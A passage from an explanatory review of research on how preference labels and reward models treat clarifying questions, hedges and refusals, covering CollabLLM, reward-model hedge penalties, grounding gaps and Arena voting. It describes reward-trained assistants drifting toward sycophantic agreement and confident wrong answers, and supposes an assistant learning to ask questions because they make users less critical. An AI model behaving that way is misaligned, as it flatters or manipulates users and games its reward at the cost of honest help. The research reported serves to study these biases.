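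The results were weaker when the model could choose whether to ask. The Llama 2 version asked on 56% of questions and had an F1 score of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking on the same share of questions chosen at random. By that measure, the model was only slightly better than chance at picking when a clarifying question would help. It did better at recognising when it could safely answer at once, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choice. Its F1 score was also far below that of the version that always asked, though F1 doesn't account for the extra turns.

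Before training on outcome labels, this model asked for clarification on about 12% of questions. Training on those labels, which were based on what happened next, pushed it strongly toward asking, even though ties went to the immediate answer. The researchers didn't train a matching model on single-turn comparisons between clarifying questions and answers, so it isn't clear whether those would have made it ask less often.

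### Who labelled the ordinary reward model's data?

Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate that single-turn labelling makes assistants presume too much, because raters may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question that leaves the request unanswered. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it didn't have people judge the same replies with and without the later turns of the conversation.

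Starling-RM-7B-alpha, the reward model that stood in for ordinary judging, was trained on the Nectar dataset. Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each. Each set of seven makes 21 pairs, which gives the 3.8 million comparisons that Zhang, Knox and Choi mention. GPT-4 ranked the responses, and this AI feedback took the place of human ratings, according to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

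The ordinary reward model's poor performance therefore can't result directly from low pay or a time limit. If anything, it suggests that judging only the next reply causes problems even when the judge isn't in a hurry. But GPT-4 had been trained partly on human preferences, so it may have picked up raters' habits.

The reward model in that test also ranked only six clarifying questions against one another, with no direct answer among them. Its rankings show that a judge who sees only the next reply is worse at telling a useful question from a useless one, but not that such a judge would prefer the Ronaldo answer to a useful question.

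### Scoring the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge does face that choice. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words using the NLTK toolkit. One reply immediately supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply first asks about the user's preferences.

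An AI judge that scored immediate helpfulness preferred the code, which looked more complete, to the clarifying question. A check on whether the code worked gave both replies zero, since the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. When Wu and colleagues simulated the rest of each conversation, the question scored much higher than the code. In the conversation that began with code, the simulated user had a chance to correct the reply's assumptions, but the final program still failed.

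This is the reversal expected from the football example, and unlike the test by Zhang, Knox and Choi, this test allowed for corrections. But it is a single example with an AI model as the judge, and the researchers chose it to illustrate their method.

The method scores a reply by the average value of the conversations that could follow it. A language model simulates the user for a few more turns, and the score combines task success, a penalty for how much text the user has to read and write, and an AI judge's rating of the interaction. The penalty corresponds to c in the asking rule. In document editing, looking one to three turns ahead worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward also counted length and engagement.

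The resulting assistant asked more questions, including more unnecessary ones. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the model it started from. On the unambiguous ones, it asked 28% of the time instead of 10%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous requests are. If only one request in ten were ambiguous, about 83% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

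*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) focuses on avoiding irrelevant questions. An earlier method trained a model only on its most successful conversations, so the model never learned to recognize a bad line of questioning. Dou and Liu generate ten simulated conversations for each task, rank them by how likely each makes an ideal final answer, and train the model to prefer the best to the worst. They report a 9.32% improvement on a standard test with simulated users and AI judges.

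More recent work has made the model more selective about when it asks questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took about 4,900 detailed requests to a commercial assistant, removed some of the details, and rewarded a model for recovering them through questions. Each question earned credit for the facts it brought out immediately and for how complete the final answer was likely to be. After training, the model asked questions on about 90% of vague requests but only 5% of complete ones. Simply telling the same model to ask questions led it to do so on 43% of complete requests.

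Removing the lookahead value lowered the quality of the final answers from 0.64 to 0.58 on requests with an unclear goal, and from 0.67 to 0.60 on requests that also lacked details. The model without it still received credit for every useful question, so this test shows that looking ahead helps a model choose among questions. The test doesn't simulate a rater who gives questions no credit.

The simulated users in that work answered every relevant question without complaint, and the researchers say the gains are probably an upper limit. The trained model's tendency to ask questions carried over only partly to other data. On ambiguous questions from the dataset that Zhang, Knox and Choi used, it asked for clarification 16% of the time, up from 1%.

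M R and colleagues trained an assistant to recover missing details before it generated an image. With a simulated user who answered one question for each hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details, against 28% for the untrained one. When neither could ask questions, they recovered about 14% and 15%, so the benefit evidently came from better questions rather than better guesses about what people usually want.

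### Do real users prefer the result?

Wu and colleagues had 201 MTurk workers write a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Users of CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model. The workers received a fixed $10 per conversation, so a pointless question would have taken up their time without extra pay, much as it would have for Anthropic's raters. But these workers experienced the rest of the conversation before giving their final ratings.

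A third group used the untrained model with an instruction to be proactive. This group took about 6% longer than people using it without that instruction, and one member complained that the model asked "the same questions over and over". Asking more questions evidently isn't enough to please people. CollabLLM's gain may not have come only from its questions, because its training also rewarded task success, brevity and engagement.

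In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) adapted this study for 283 people and got a less encouraging result. They trained one assistant the usual way, with a language model instructed to act like a user. People preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin flip. They trained a second assistant with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, and people preferred that one 58.1% of the time.

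Models that play the user tend to cooperate and write tidy, predictable messages. An assistant trained with them may learn to expect a quick, complete answer to every question. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Such a simulator can therefore make c in the asking rule look too low and the chance of a correct answer after asking look too high.

The two studies measured different things, though. Suh and colleagues showed participants two replies at every turn and asked them to pick one before the conversation continued, so a question could lose for the same reason it might in ordinary preference data. Their training also rewarded good conversations in general, so the 50.6% figure is weak evidence about clarifying questions in particular.

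The study by M R and colleagues comes closer to testing questions alone. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to recreate a reference image with either the trained or the untrained assistant. People using the trained one got closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. Both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them or they had asked 15 questions. The study supports training on outcomes as a way to choose what to ask, but it doesn't test whether an assistant can identify when no question is needed.

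*CollabSciReM* (2026) describes similar training for scientific discussions and a blind study in which people with advanced degrees rated the resulting model's interaction quality at 6.76 out of 10. This was above the base model but level with a version trained on more general conversation rewards. The resulting model's advantage in logical justification was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

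### Can satisfaction make questions look too good?

Judgements made at the end of a conversation can still be unsound. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people to test how clarifying questions affect the way users check an answer. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received a recommendation directly. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week might get a plan that took two weeks.

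People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied than the other group. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted more of the correct recommendations unchanged (76% compared with 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about.

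Some of the extra satisfaction was deserved, since the recommendations reflected the preferences people had just given. But an assistant trained to maximise satisfaction at the end of a conversation could learn to ask questions because they make users less critical. That would bias the training signal toward asking questions, the opposite of the error that single-turn judging may cause.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback later still, after the user has acted on the advice and seen a simulated result. A shopper would rate the assistant after learning whether the product met their needs, not while still pleased with the conversation. The person with the smart lock would know that it arrived a week late before giving a score. But the simulation has to include that late delivery. If every plan works in the simulation, users would still reward the faulty recommendation.

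## Do the labels and the trained models disfavour questions and hedges?

Preference datasets record which reply won each comparison, so researchers can count how often hedges and questions appear in winning and losing replies. Both appear somewhat more often in losing replies, by a small margin for hedges and a larger one for questions. Much bigger effects appear later, in reward models and trained assistants.

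### Hedges among chosen and rejected replies

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for weakeners, which are hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and strengtheners, which are claims of confidence such as "I'm 100% certain". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, appearing in 2.95% of them and 2.72% of chosen ones.

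In 1,000 comparisons, that comes to about 50 losing responses with hedges and 45 winning ones. In direct comparisons, text with weakeners also won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with strengtheners. If the 9% is a gap in percentage points, hedged text beat plain text about 45.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.18 in reward scores. If it is a ratio, hedged text won about 47.6% of the time, and the gap is 0.09.

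So these labels disfavour expressions of doubt without favouring expressions of confidence. An assistant trained on them would learn to stop hedging, and readers tend to take an unhedged answer as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of answers, and the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began "I'm certain it's".

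The figures pool four datasets, so the lean could come mostly from one of them, or run the other way in another. Two of the datasets came from OpenAI, one containing answers to questions and the other summaries. The third was Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and the fourth was synthetic. A hedge in a summary may only report that the original writer was unsure.

Hedged replies may also lose because they are worse. In a separate test by the same team, nine language models answered multiple-choice exam questions. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, and those with weakeners 32%. If the hedged replies in the preference datasets were also less accurate, careful raters would have rejected them more often for good reason. Because the difference is only half a percentage point, this could explain all of it.

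### What a hedge is worth to its reader

Rejecting hedges counts as a tilt only if informed users would have wanted them. Zhou and colleagues measured the value of hedges with a trivia game. Players saw a question about an obscure capital city and an AI agent's answer, then either relied on the answer or said they would look it up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, so a player who relied on all of them would finish with zero points.

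In one version, Marvin sounded confident only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. Players made the correct decision 97% of the time over 50 rounds, enough to come close to the maximum of 25 points.

In two other versions, Marvin's wording was misleading on five of the first 20 questions, and confident mistakes did more lasting damage than needless hedges. Players who saw five confident mistakes made the correct decision 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% later, when the wording was reliable again. Players who saw five needless hedges did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

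The experiment was small, with 25 people in each version, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players, which makes the results look better. No real assistant hedges as reliably as Marvin did in the first version. Still, the game shows a benefit that a preference rater cannot see. Players learned what a hedge meant from dozens of answers, but a rater sees only one, and if that answer is right, the hedge looks unnecessary. Showing the rater the next turn would not fix this, because the benefit builds up over many separate questions.

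### How reward models score a hedge

Reward models seem to penalise hedges far more heavily than the labels do. Zhou and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on the same four datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies built from 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty (strengtheners) scored 0.82, and replies expressing uncertainty (weakeners) scored −1.86.

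If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the labels, plain text won only a little more than half the time. Part of the difference arises because the test asked for a capital city, where extra words before the answer add little. Replies with strengtheners also scored 3.21 points below plain ones. Hedged replies scored another 2.68 points lower, which still implies that raters would choose the confident wording over the hedged one about 94% of the time.

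*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that includes newer reward models. It examined the OpenAssistant model and four others near the top of a leading benchmark, three of which belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The questions covered maths, common sense and general knowledge, and all had known answers.

Fein and colleagues first set out how a capable reward model should rank four replies, from best to worst: a plain correct answer, a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. They created the hedged replies by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the answer.

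All five models got the bottom of the ranking wrong, scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Given "It's Canberra, I think" and "It's Sydney", such a model would sometimes score the wrong city higher because it was stated without a hedge.

The team then tried to remove the penalty. They took the reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction inside the model that corresponds to hedging, and removing that component from new activations reduced the bias in every model. Afterwards, the models scored the plain version higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher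 where they had ranked them wrongly. So the reward models evidently contained some information about when doubt was justified, but a blanket penalty on hedged wording had outweighed it.

This test covered only one stock phrase, on questions with a single right answer. It doesn't show how reward models treat hedges in essays or advice, and it included no clarifying questions.

### Did training make assistants sound surer?

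Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, using prompts that asked the models to express how certain they were. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base models and a version fine-tuned on example answers produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions, but the chat versions had been both fine-tuned on example answers and trained with RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

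RLHF produced more strengtheners even though the labels slightly disfavoured them, probably because of the prompts. The reward model scored plain answers highest, but a model told to state its certainty can't give one. It has to use either confident or hedged wording, and the reward model scored confident wording much higher.

With a standard exam prompt that didn't mention certainty, only about 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt, and many of the unmarked answers were wrong. But training data can also encourage hedging, as it probably did with InstructGPT, which hedged too much.

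### Questions among chosen and rejected replies

The best count for questions comes from UltraFeedback, a large dataset labelled by an AI model. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found questions in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of dispreferred ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). About 43% of the replies containing a question were preferred, so the labels disfavour questions more clearly than they disfavour hedges.

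However, the researchers counted any question in the reply, whether it was a clarifying question such as "Which version are you using?", a "Does that help?" after a complete answer, or a rhetorical question in an essay. Clarifying questions may be only a small part of the total, and they could do better or worse than the rest. An AI wrote the labels, so hurried or underpaid raters can't have directly caused the lean.

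It can be hard to tell why a rater rejected a reply that asks a question. In an example from Anthropic's human-labelled data, reproduced by Oprea and Bâra (2026) in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a user says they feel much better when drunk. The chosen reply suggests breathing exercises and mindfulness. The rejected reply sensibly asks how the user feels when they don't drink, but first says it's glad the user is enjoying their alcohol. A count of how often replies with questions are rejected would include this one, even though the rater may have objected only to its first sentence.

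Length also complicates the comparison, because clarifying questions are usually short. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. The older OpenAssistant model favoured the padded answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that bias but overcorrected, and these models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A 20-word question might therefore score lower for its brevity under one reward model and higher under another, regardless of its merits.

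### Do trained assistants ask less?

Shaikh and colleagues measured three kinds of what they call grounding acts, the things people say to make sure they understand each other. A clarifying question checks the meaning of something already said, as when a student says she is like the president of her class and the teacher replies, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgement, such as "I see," signals understanding.

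"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the model's message and the human's. Across the collections, the models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than the humans' messages.

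To find out whether preference training contributes to this, the researchers examined Llama models trained on a mixture of human datasets, including Anthropic's and the volunteer-rated OpenAssistant. Some were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% after PPO and 12.1% after DPO. Those averages combine all three acts, so they don't show how far clarifying questions alone fell.

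Agreement with the humans fell much further, by 39.0% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO. Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the model and the human used the same act at the same point no more often than by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The measure matters because a model could ask questions as often as humans do but put every one in the wrong place.

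The table shows results for the emotional support conversations, with kappa multiplied by 100. The kappa in the first row measures agreement between two humans. Mistral is an open model that the team trained, using UltraFeedback for the preference stage.

| Who wrote the message | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions | Kappa for clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.87% | 3.05% | 48.45 |
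| GPT-3.5 | 10.76% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.26% | 0.35% | −0.61 |
| Mistral before preference training | 20.03% | 0.47% | 12.39 |
| Mistral after preference training | 15.99% | 0.93% | 9.79 |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt to ask | 42.32% | 1.16% | −1.65 |

Mistral asked clarifying questions more often after preference training, even though its labels came from a dataset in which questions tended to lose. Its agreement with the humans fell slightly. Both changes are well within the margins of error. The researchers cut each conversation to at most 22 messages, so the supporters had roughly 1,100 turns between them, and the rise from 0.47% to 0.93% is from about five questions to about ten. Working backwards from kappa, about two questions fell where the human had also asked for clarification, both before and after training, so the extra questions fell where the human had not.

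Measurements at ten points during Mistral's preference training give a somewhat firmer result. Agreement tended to fall as training went on for clarifying questions (a correlation of −0.78), follow-ups and acknowledgements. It showed no such trend during training on example answers.

The last row of the table shows what happened when the team prompted GPT-3.5 to ask for clarification when necessary, keep the conversation going with follow-up questions, and acknowledge feelings. Follow-up questions nearly quadrupled, to well above the human rate, and their kappa rose from 12.47 to 26.41, so some of them were better placed. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.16% of messages, but their kappa of −1.65 is almost exactly the value that results when none coincides with a human's. A prompt can evidently make a model ask more questions without helping it recognise what is unclear.

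Copying the human supporters isn't necessarily the right goal. They were crowdworkers, and a second human agreed with them only moderately about when to clarify. A model could ask a good question where the supporter didn't ask one. But emotional support is a delicate task, and a model that almost never asks where people do is probably assuming too much.

### Do people mark down replies that admit limits?

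Raters compare deferrals with replies that at least attempt an answer. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied 5,240 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo rated each reply on most of 29 properties, such as friendliness, relevance and whether it "admits limits". The researchers estimated how much each property changed a reply's chance of winning when the two replies were otherwise equal.

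In all nine groups of requests, including advice, creative writing and factual questions, admitting limits was among the three properties that people liked least. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests. Some of the users who made them presumably wanted help that the assistant was right not to give, so their votes are a poor guide to whether a deferral was justified.

The same analysis found that people punish mistakes only mildly. A reply with fewer severe errors than an otherwise equal rival won about 63% of the time. Having fewer minor errors made no difference. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, chose the reply with fewer severe errors 76% of the time. Deferring an answer helps mainly by avoiding errors, so voters who often miss errors or don't mind them have little reason to prefer a reply that defers.

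Yet among the 459 requests whose intent was unclear, helping to clarify that intent was one of the three properties these voters liked most, while admitting limits was again one of the least liked. People apparently distinguish between an assistant working out what they want and one giving up. This is the best evidence against a general dislike of clarifying questions, though the property may also cover replies that spell out several interpretations without asking anything.

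Li and colleagues also tried using these preferences to manipulate results. They told GPT-3.5 to give answers with the three least-liked properties for each kind of request, which usually included admitting limits. On 80 requests, its wins against a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo answers dropped from 19 to 3. The instruction combined three properties, and two of the researchers served as the judges, so the drop can't measure the effect of deferral alone.

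In Anthropic's data, by contrast, Oprea and Bâra found refusals in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected replies. Including the presence of a refusal as an input to a reward model raised its accuracy only from 72% to 74%, the smallest gain of the four features they tried.

That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the detector probably counted many ordinary phrases as refusals. Almost three-quarters of replies is an implausibly high refusal rate for a dataset largely about everyday help. Refusing also differs from deferring, since an assistant that doesn't know a train time but suggests the station's website is still offering some help, unlike one that won't explain how to pick a lock. The count also pools the helpfulness and harmlessness data, which could hide opposite preferences in the two.

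*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence in favour of deferrals. It used GPT-4o to compare chosen and rejected replies in long conversations against a list of principles for good communication. In every dataset examined, including the helpfulness part of Anthropic's, a significant share of chosen replies were better at recognising the assistant's own limits than the rejected ones. But GPT-4o applied the principles while also deciding which reply was better overall, so it may have rated the reply it chose as better on every principle.

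The studies also cover different kinds of conversation. Li and colleagues excluded multi-turn exchanges, while Ramnath and colleagues used only conversations with at least four user messages. The reply "I can't look that up" may disappoint someone who has just opened a chat but be welcome to someone who has already caught the assistant inventing things.

### How training enlarges a small lean

A lean of a few percentage points in the labels can change an assistant's behaviour a great deal. Suppose raters choose an immediate answer over a clarifying question 55% of the time. The gap in reward scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out the effect of a change in the score gap on the ideal trained assistant:

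new odds of answering = old odds × e^(gap / λ)

λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a smaller λ lets training change the model more. λ is the inverse of the β that Shapira and colleagues use, so a λ of 0.1 is a β of 10. With a gap of 0.20 and a λ of 0.1, the odds of answering rise by a factor of about 7.4. If the starting model asks a question 20% of the time, its odds of answering are 4 to 1. After training, the odds are about 30 to 1, and the model asks a question about 3% of the time.

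The change is this large because a λ of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Odds of 55 to 45 are only about 1.22 to 1, but raising them to that power gives about 7.4 to 1. The table shows how often an assistant that asks 20% of the time before training would ask afterward.

| Labels favouring the answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
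| 52% | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| 55% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

Training enlarges a lean toward questions (the first row) as readily as a lean toward immediate answers, whether or not the lean is justified. If raters rightly prefer immediate answers on clear requests and questions on ambiguous ones, strong training produces an assistant that asks at the right times. The damage comes from requests where more than half of the labels go to the wrong kind of response.

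Working conditions could have this effect without influencing every rater. In an example with invented figures, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume that 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and that strain shifts those raters' choices by 15 percentage points toward immediate answers. This shifts the whole dataset by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. With a λ of 0.1, that would cut how often the trained model asks a question from 20% to about 7%. The researchers say that the size of the effect in real systems remains to be measured.

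### Which assumptions does the calculation need?

The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. The effect of the penalty weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer doubles every score, a λ of 0.2 has the effect that 0.1 had before, so the same published weight can have very different effects in two projects.

The table also treats all questions as equally good and all answers as equally good. This matters because Shapira and colleagues show that, under strong pressure, the direction of the change depends on which group has more of the very highest scores, which may not be the group with the higher average.

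Suppose every immediate answer to a request scores 0, while nine in ten of the questions the model might ask score −0.3 and the other one in ten scores 0.7. On average, questions score 0.20 lower than immediate answers. But with a λ of 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the best questions by about 1,100, so the assistant ends up asking a question 96% of the time, almost always one of the best ones.

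So an assistant can still learn to ask questions despite an average preference against them, but only if the reward model recognises good ones. The ordinary reward model that Zhang, Knox and Choi tested did this poorly.

A simple win rate can mislead for a similar reason. Shapira and colleagues measure bias using only mixed pairs, which here would each compare a question with an answer. They convert each pair's win rate into log-odds and take the average. If answers win 55% of the time in nine such pairs but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.11, a slight lean toward questions, because the near-unanimous pair outweighs the nine close ones.

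The counts of hedges and questions in existing datasets don't isolate pairs in which one reply asks a clarifying question and the other answers immediately. In UltraFeedback, a comparison in which both replies contain a question adds to both percentages, although it provides no evidence about asking versus answering. Measuring the preference for immediate answers properly would require finding the mixed pairs and collecting enough votes on each to estimate a win rate, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

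### Does the predicted drift happen?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with that answer and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the corrections a higher one on the rest.

They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less on prompts where it favoured correction. This supports the central prediction that the reward gap on a prompt determines which way behaviour moves.

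The same selection method could also select against clarifying questions. Suppose one reply in five is a question and every answer scores slightly higher than every question. A question would then be chosen from four replies only if all four were questions, which happens 0.16% of the time. The size of the score gap makes no difference, because the choice depends only on which reply ranks first. In practice scores overlap, so some questions would be selected over answers.

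Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents the drift. In the 55% example, the developer would subtract 0.20 from the score of every immediate answer, and the trained assistant would go on asking 20% of the time. They haven't tested this correction in training. It would keep the rate of asking where it started, which helps only if the starting model already asked about the right amount. It also requires reliable detection of the behaviour, and clarifying questions may be easier to detect than subtle agreement.

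### How often do newer models ask?

Zhou et al. and Shaikh et al. measured assistants from 2023, so the rates of hedging and asking questions they found can't be assumed to hold for current products. Training now uses more AI-written labels and more rewards that a program can check. The 2026 results on hedges are more recent, but they concern reward models, whose bias a developer can correct or outweigh before it reaches the assistant.

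Some newer studies that trained assistants to ask questions also measured how often the models asked before that training. On ambiguous questions, the starting model in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* asked for clarification 1% of the time, and CollabLLM's starting model did so 16% of the time. These were models that researchers could retrain, and the leading commercial assistants may behave differently.

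A model that rarely asks questions can still ask them at the wrong times. If one request in ten were ambiguous, about 85% of the questions from CollabLLM's starting model would be unnecessary, a slightly higher share than after its training.

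## Are pay and task design the cause?

Low pay and haste are one possible reason why preference labels lean against questions and, to a lesser extent, against hedges. Raters may be unable to see what a question would lead to, or they may be following guidelines that praise directness. The questions and hedges they reject may be poor ones. Or people may like getting an answer, in which case the labels accurately reflect what users want and there is no tilt to fix.

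More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Where the lean should be strongest | What should shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and haste | Per-item workers, and replies that take long to check | Hourly pay, more time |
| Single-turn judging | Questions about ambiguous requests, whoever judges them | Showing the next turn |
| Guideline wording | Projects whose guidelines praise direct answers | Different wording |
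| Poor candidates | Pairs with vague questions or needless hedges | Better replies to choose from |
| A real liking for answers | Everywhere, including among unpaid users who see the outcome | No change to the rating work |

### Labellers with no wage and no clock

AI labellers aren't paid and have no deadline, but their labels in UltraFeedback also tend to favour answers over questions, so pay can't be the only cause.

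But AI judges may have learned the habit from people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias could pass from one model to another, and give the example of Tulu 3, an open family of models. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of Tulu's example answers and judged comparisons for its preference training, so anything GPT-4o had learned from its own raters could have reached Tulu without those raters ever seeing a Tulu reply. A developer could test for this by having a model judge the same pairs before and after its preference training. If it marked down good questions only after that training, the preference data would be the likely source.

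An AI labeller's prompt serves the same purpose as a human rater's guidelines. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, gave four language models the same guidelines that MTurk workers had used to rate clarifying questions from the search engine Bing. The models' ratings were often inconsistent and changed with the wording of the prompt. The study judged the models against the majority rating of the MTurk workers, so some of the disagreement may come from the workers' errors. Still, an AI labeller's low rating of a clarifying question may partly reflect the wording of its prompt.

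AI labels show that preference data can tilt toward immediate answers without pay or time pressure, but they can't show how much either one adds to the tilt when people do the labelling.

### Do volunteers and paid workers label differently?

If per-item pay contributes to the preference for immediate answers, that preference should be strongest among workers paid per item, weaker among hourly workers and weakest among volunteers. No published study appears to compare these groups. The existing counts don't allow the comparison because Zhou and colleagues pooled their four datasets when they counted hedges, and volunteers rated none of them.

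The models that Shaikh and colleagues tested come a little closer to showing whether pay is the cause. Their human training data combined OpenAssistant's volunteer ratings, Anthropic's paid comparisons and Stanford Human Preferences, which is built from Reddit votes. Two of the three sources were unpaid, and the models still produced fewer questions and acknowledgements after preference training. But the researchers report one result for the whole mixture, so Anthropic's data could account for most of the drop.

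Public records are too limited to show whether pay and task design are the cause. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater IDs, but usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. Anthropic's released files can't settle the question either. Logs of ordinary chatbot use have similar gaps. In *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) reports that the WildChat logs identify users by a scrambled internet address, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier.

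Even with perfect records, comparing datasets might mislead because their requests differ. Suppose every rater, paid or not, picks the clarifying question on 60% of ambiguous requests and 20% of clear ones. If 30% of the requests in a volunteer dataset are ambiguous, raters pick the question 32% of the time. If 10% of the requests in a paid dataset are ambiguous, they pick it 24% of the time. Paid raters would seem biased against clarifying questions even though pay had no effect on their choices.

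### What unpaid users vote for

Chatbot Arena provides a rough test of whether raters still favor immediate answers when no one employs them. Visitors to the site are unpaid and don't need to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A visitor writes a prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor may also continue the conversation before voting.

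These voters clearly dislike some kinds of deferral. In the votes that Li and colleagues analysed, admitting limits was among the least popular properties for every kind of request. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time and ordinary replies won 36%. (Ties presumably explain why ordinary replies won less than half.) Pasch didn't adjust for differences between requests, and people who ask for something an assistant won't provide are bound to be annoyed. But neither piece-rate pay nor a supervisor's timer can explain these votes.

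The same voters liked replies that helped to clarify an unclear request. If unpaid users welcome clarification and paid raters reject it, that would be some evidence that the cause is pay, or guidelines that discourage questions. But the comparison is imprecise, because neither the UltraFeedback count nor Li and colleagues' category isolates clarifying questions.

Arena votes are less useful for testing the effect of single-turn judging. Visitors can see what a question leads to if they continue the conversation, but Li and colleagues excluded conversations with more than one turn. The voters they studied therefore judged only the next reply, as most paid raters do.

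Kireyev looked at what users did instead of how they voted. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Comparing the two cases gives an estimate of the refusal's effect on the user. Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message after the first reply, and analyzed only requests with some sign of risky content.

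Thirteen combinations of model and chat log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them some users seem to have retried the refused request. Unpaid users evidently do dislike refusals, but how much varies widely.

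Kireyev suggests using the same method for hedges, which would be a valuable test because it needs no raters. It would work badly for clarifying questions, because a question invites another message, and so even an irritating question would look like a success.

### Satisfied now, or better off later?

Users may also prefer an answer they suspect is wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate 18 responses each. Some responses were correct, some contained invented facts, and some were refusals. Depending on the group, the refusals either said only that the system was unable to answer or added a reason, such as conflicting information. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, then with the false ones, and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

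Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. People did not think more highly of a system's answers when it sometimes refused.

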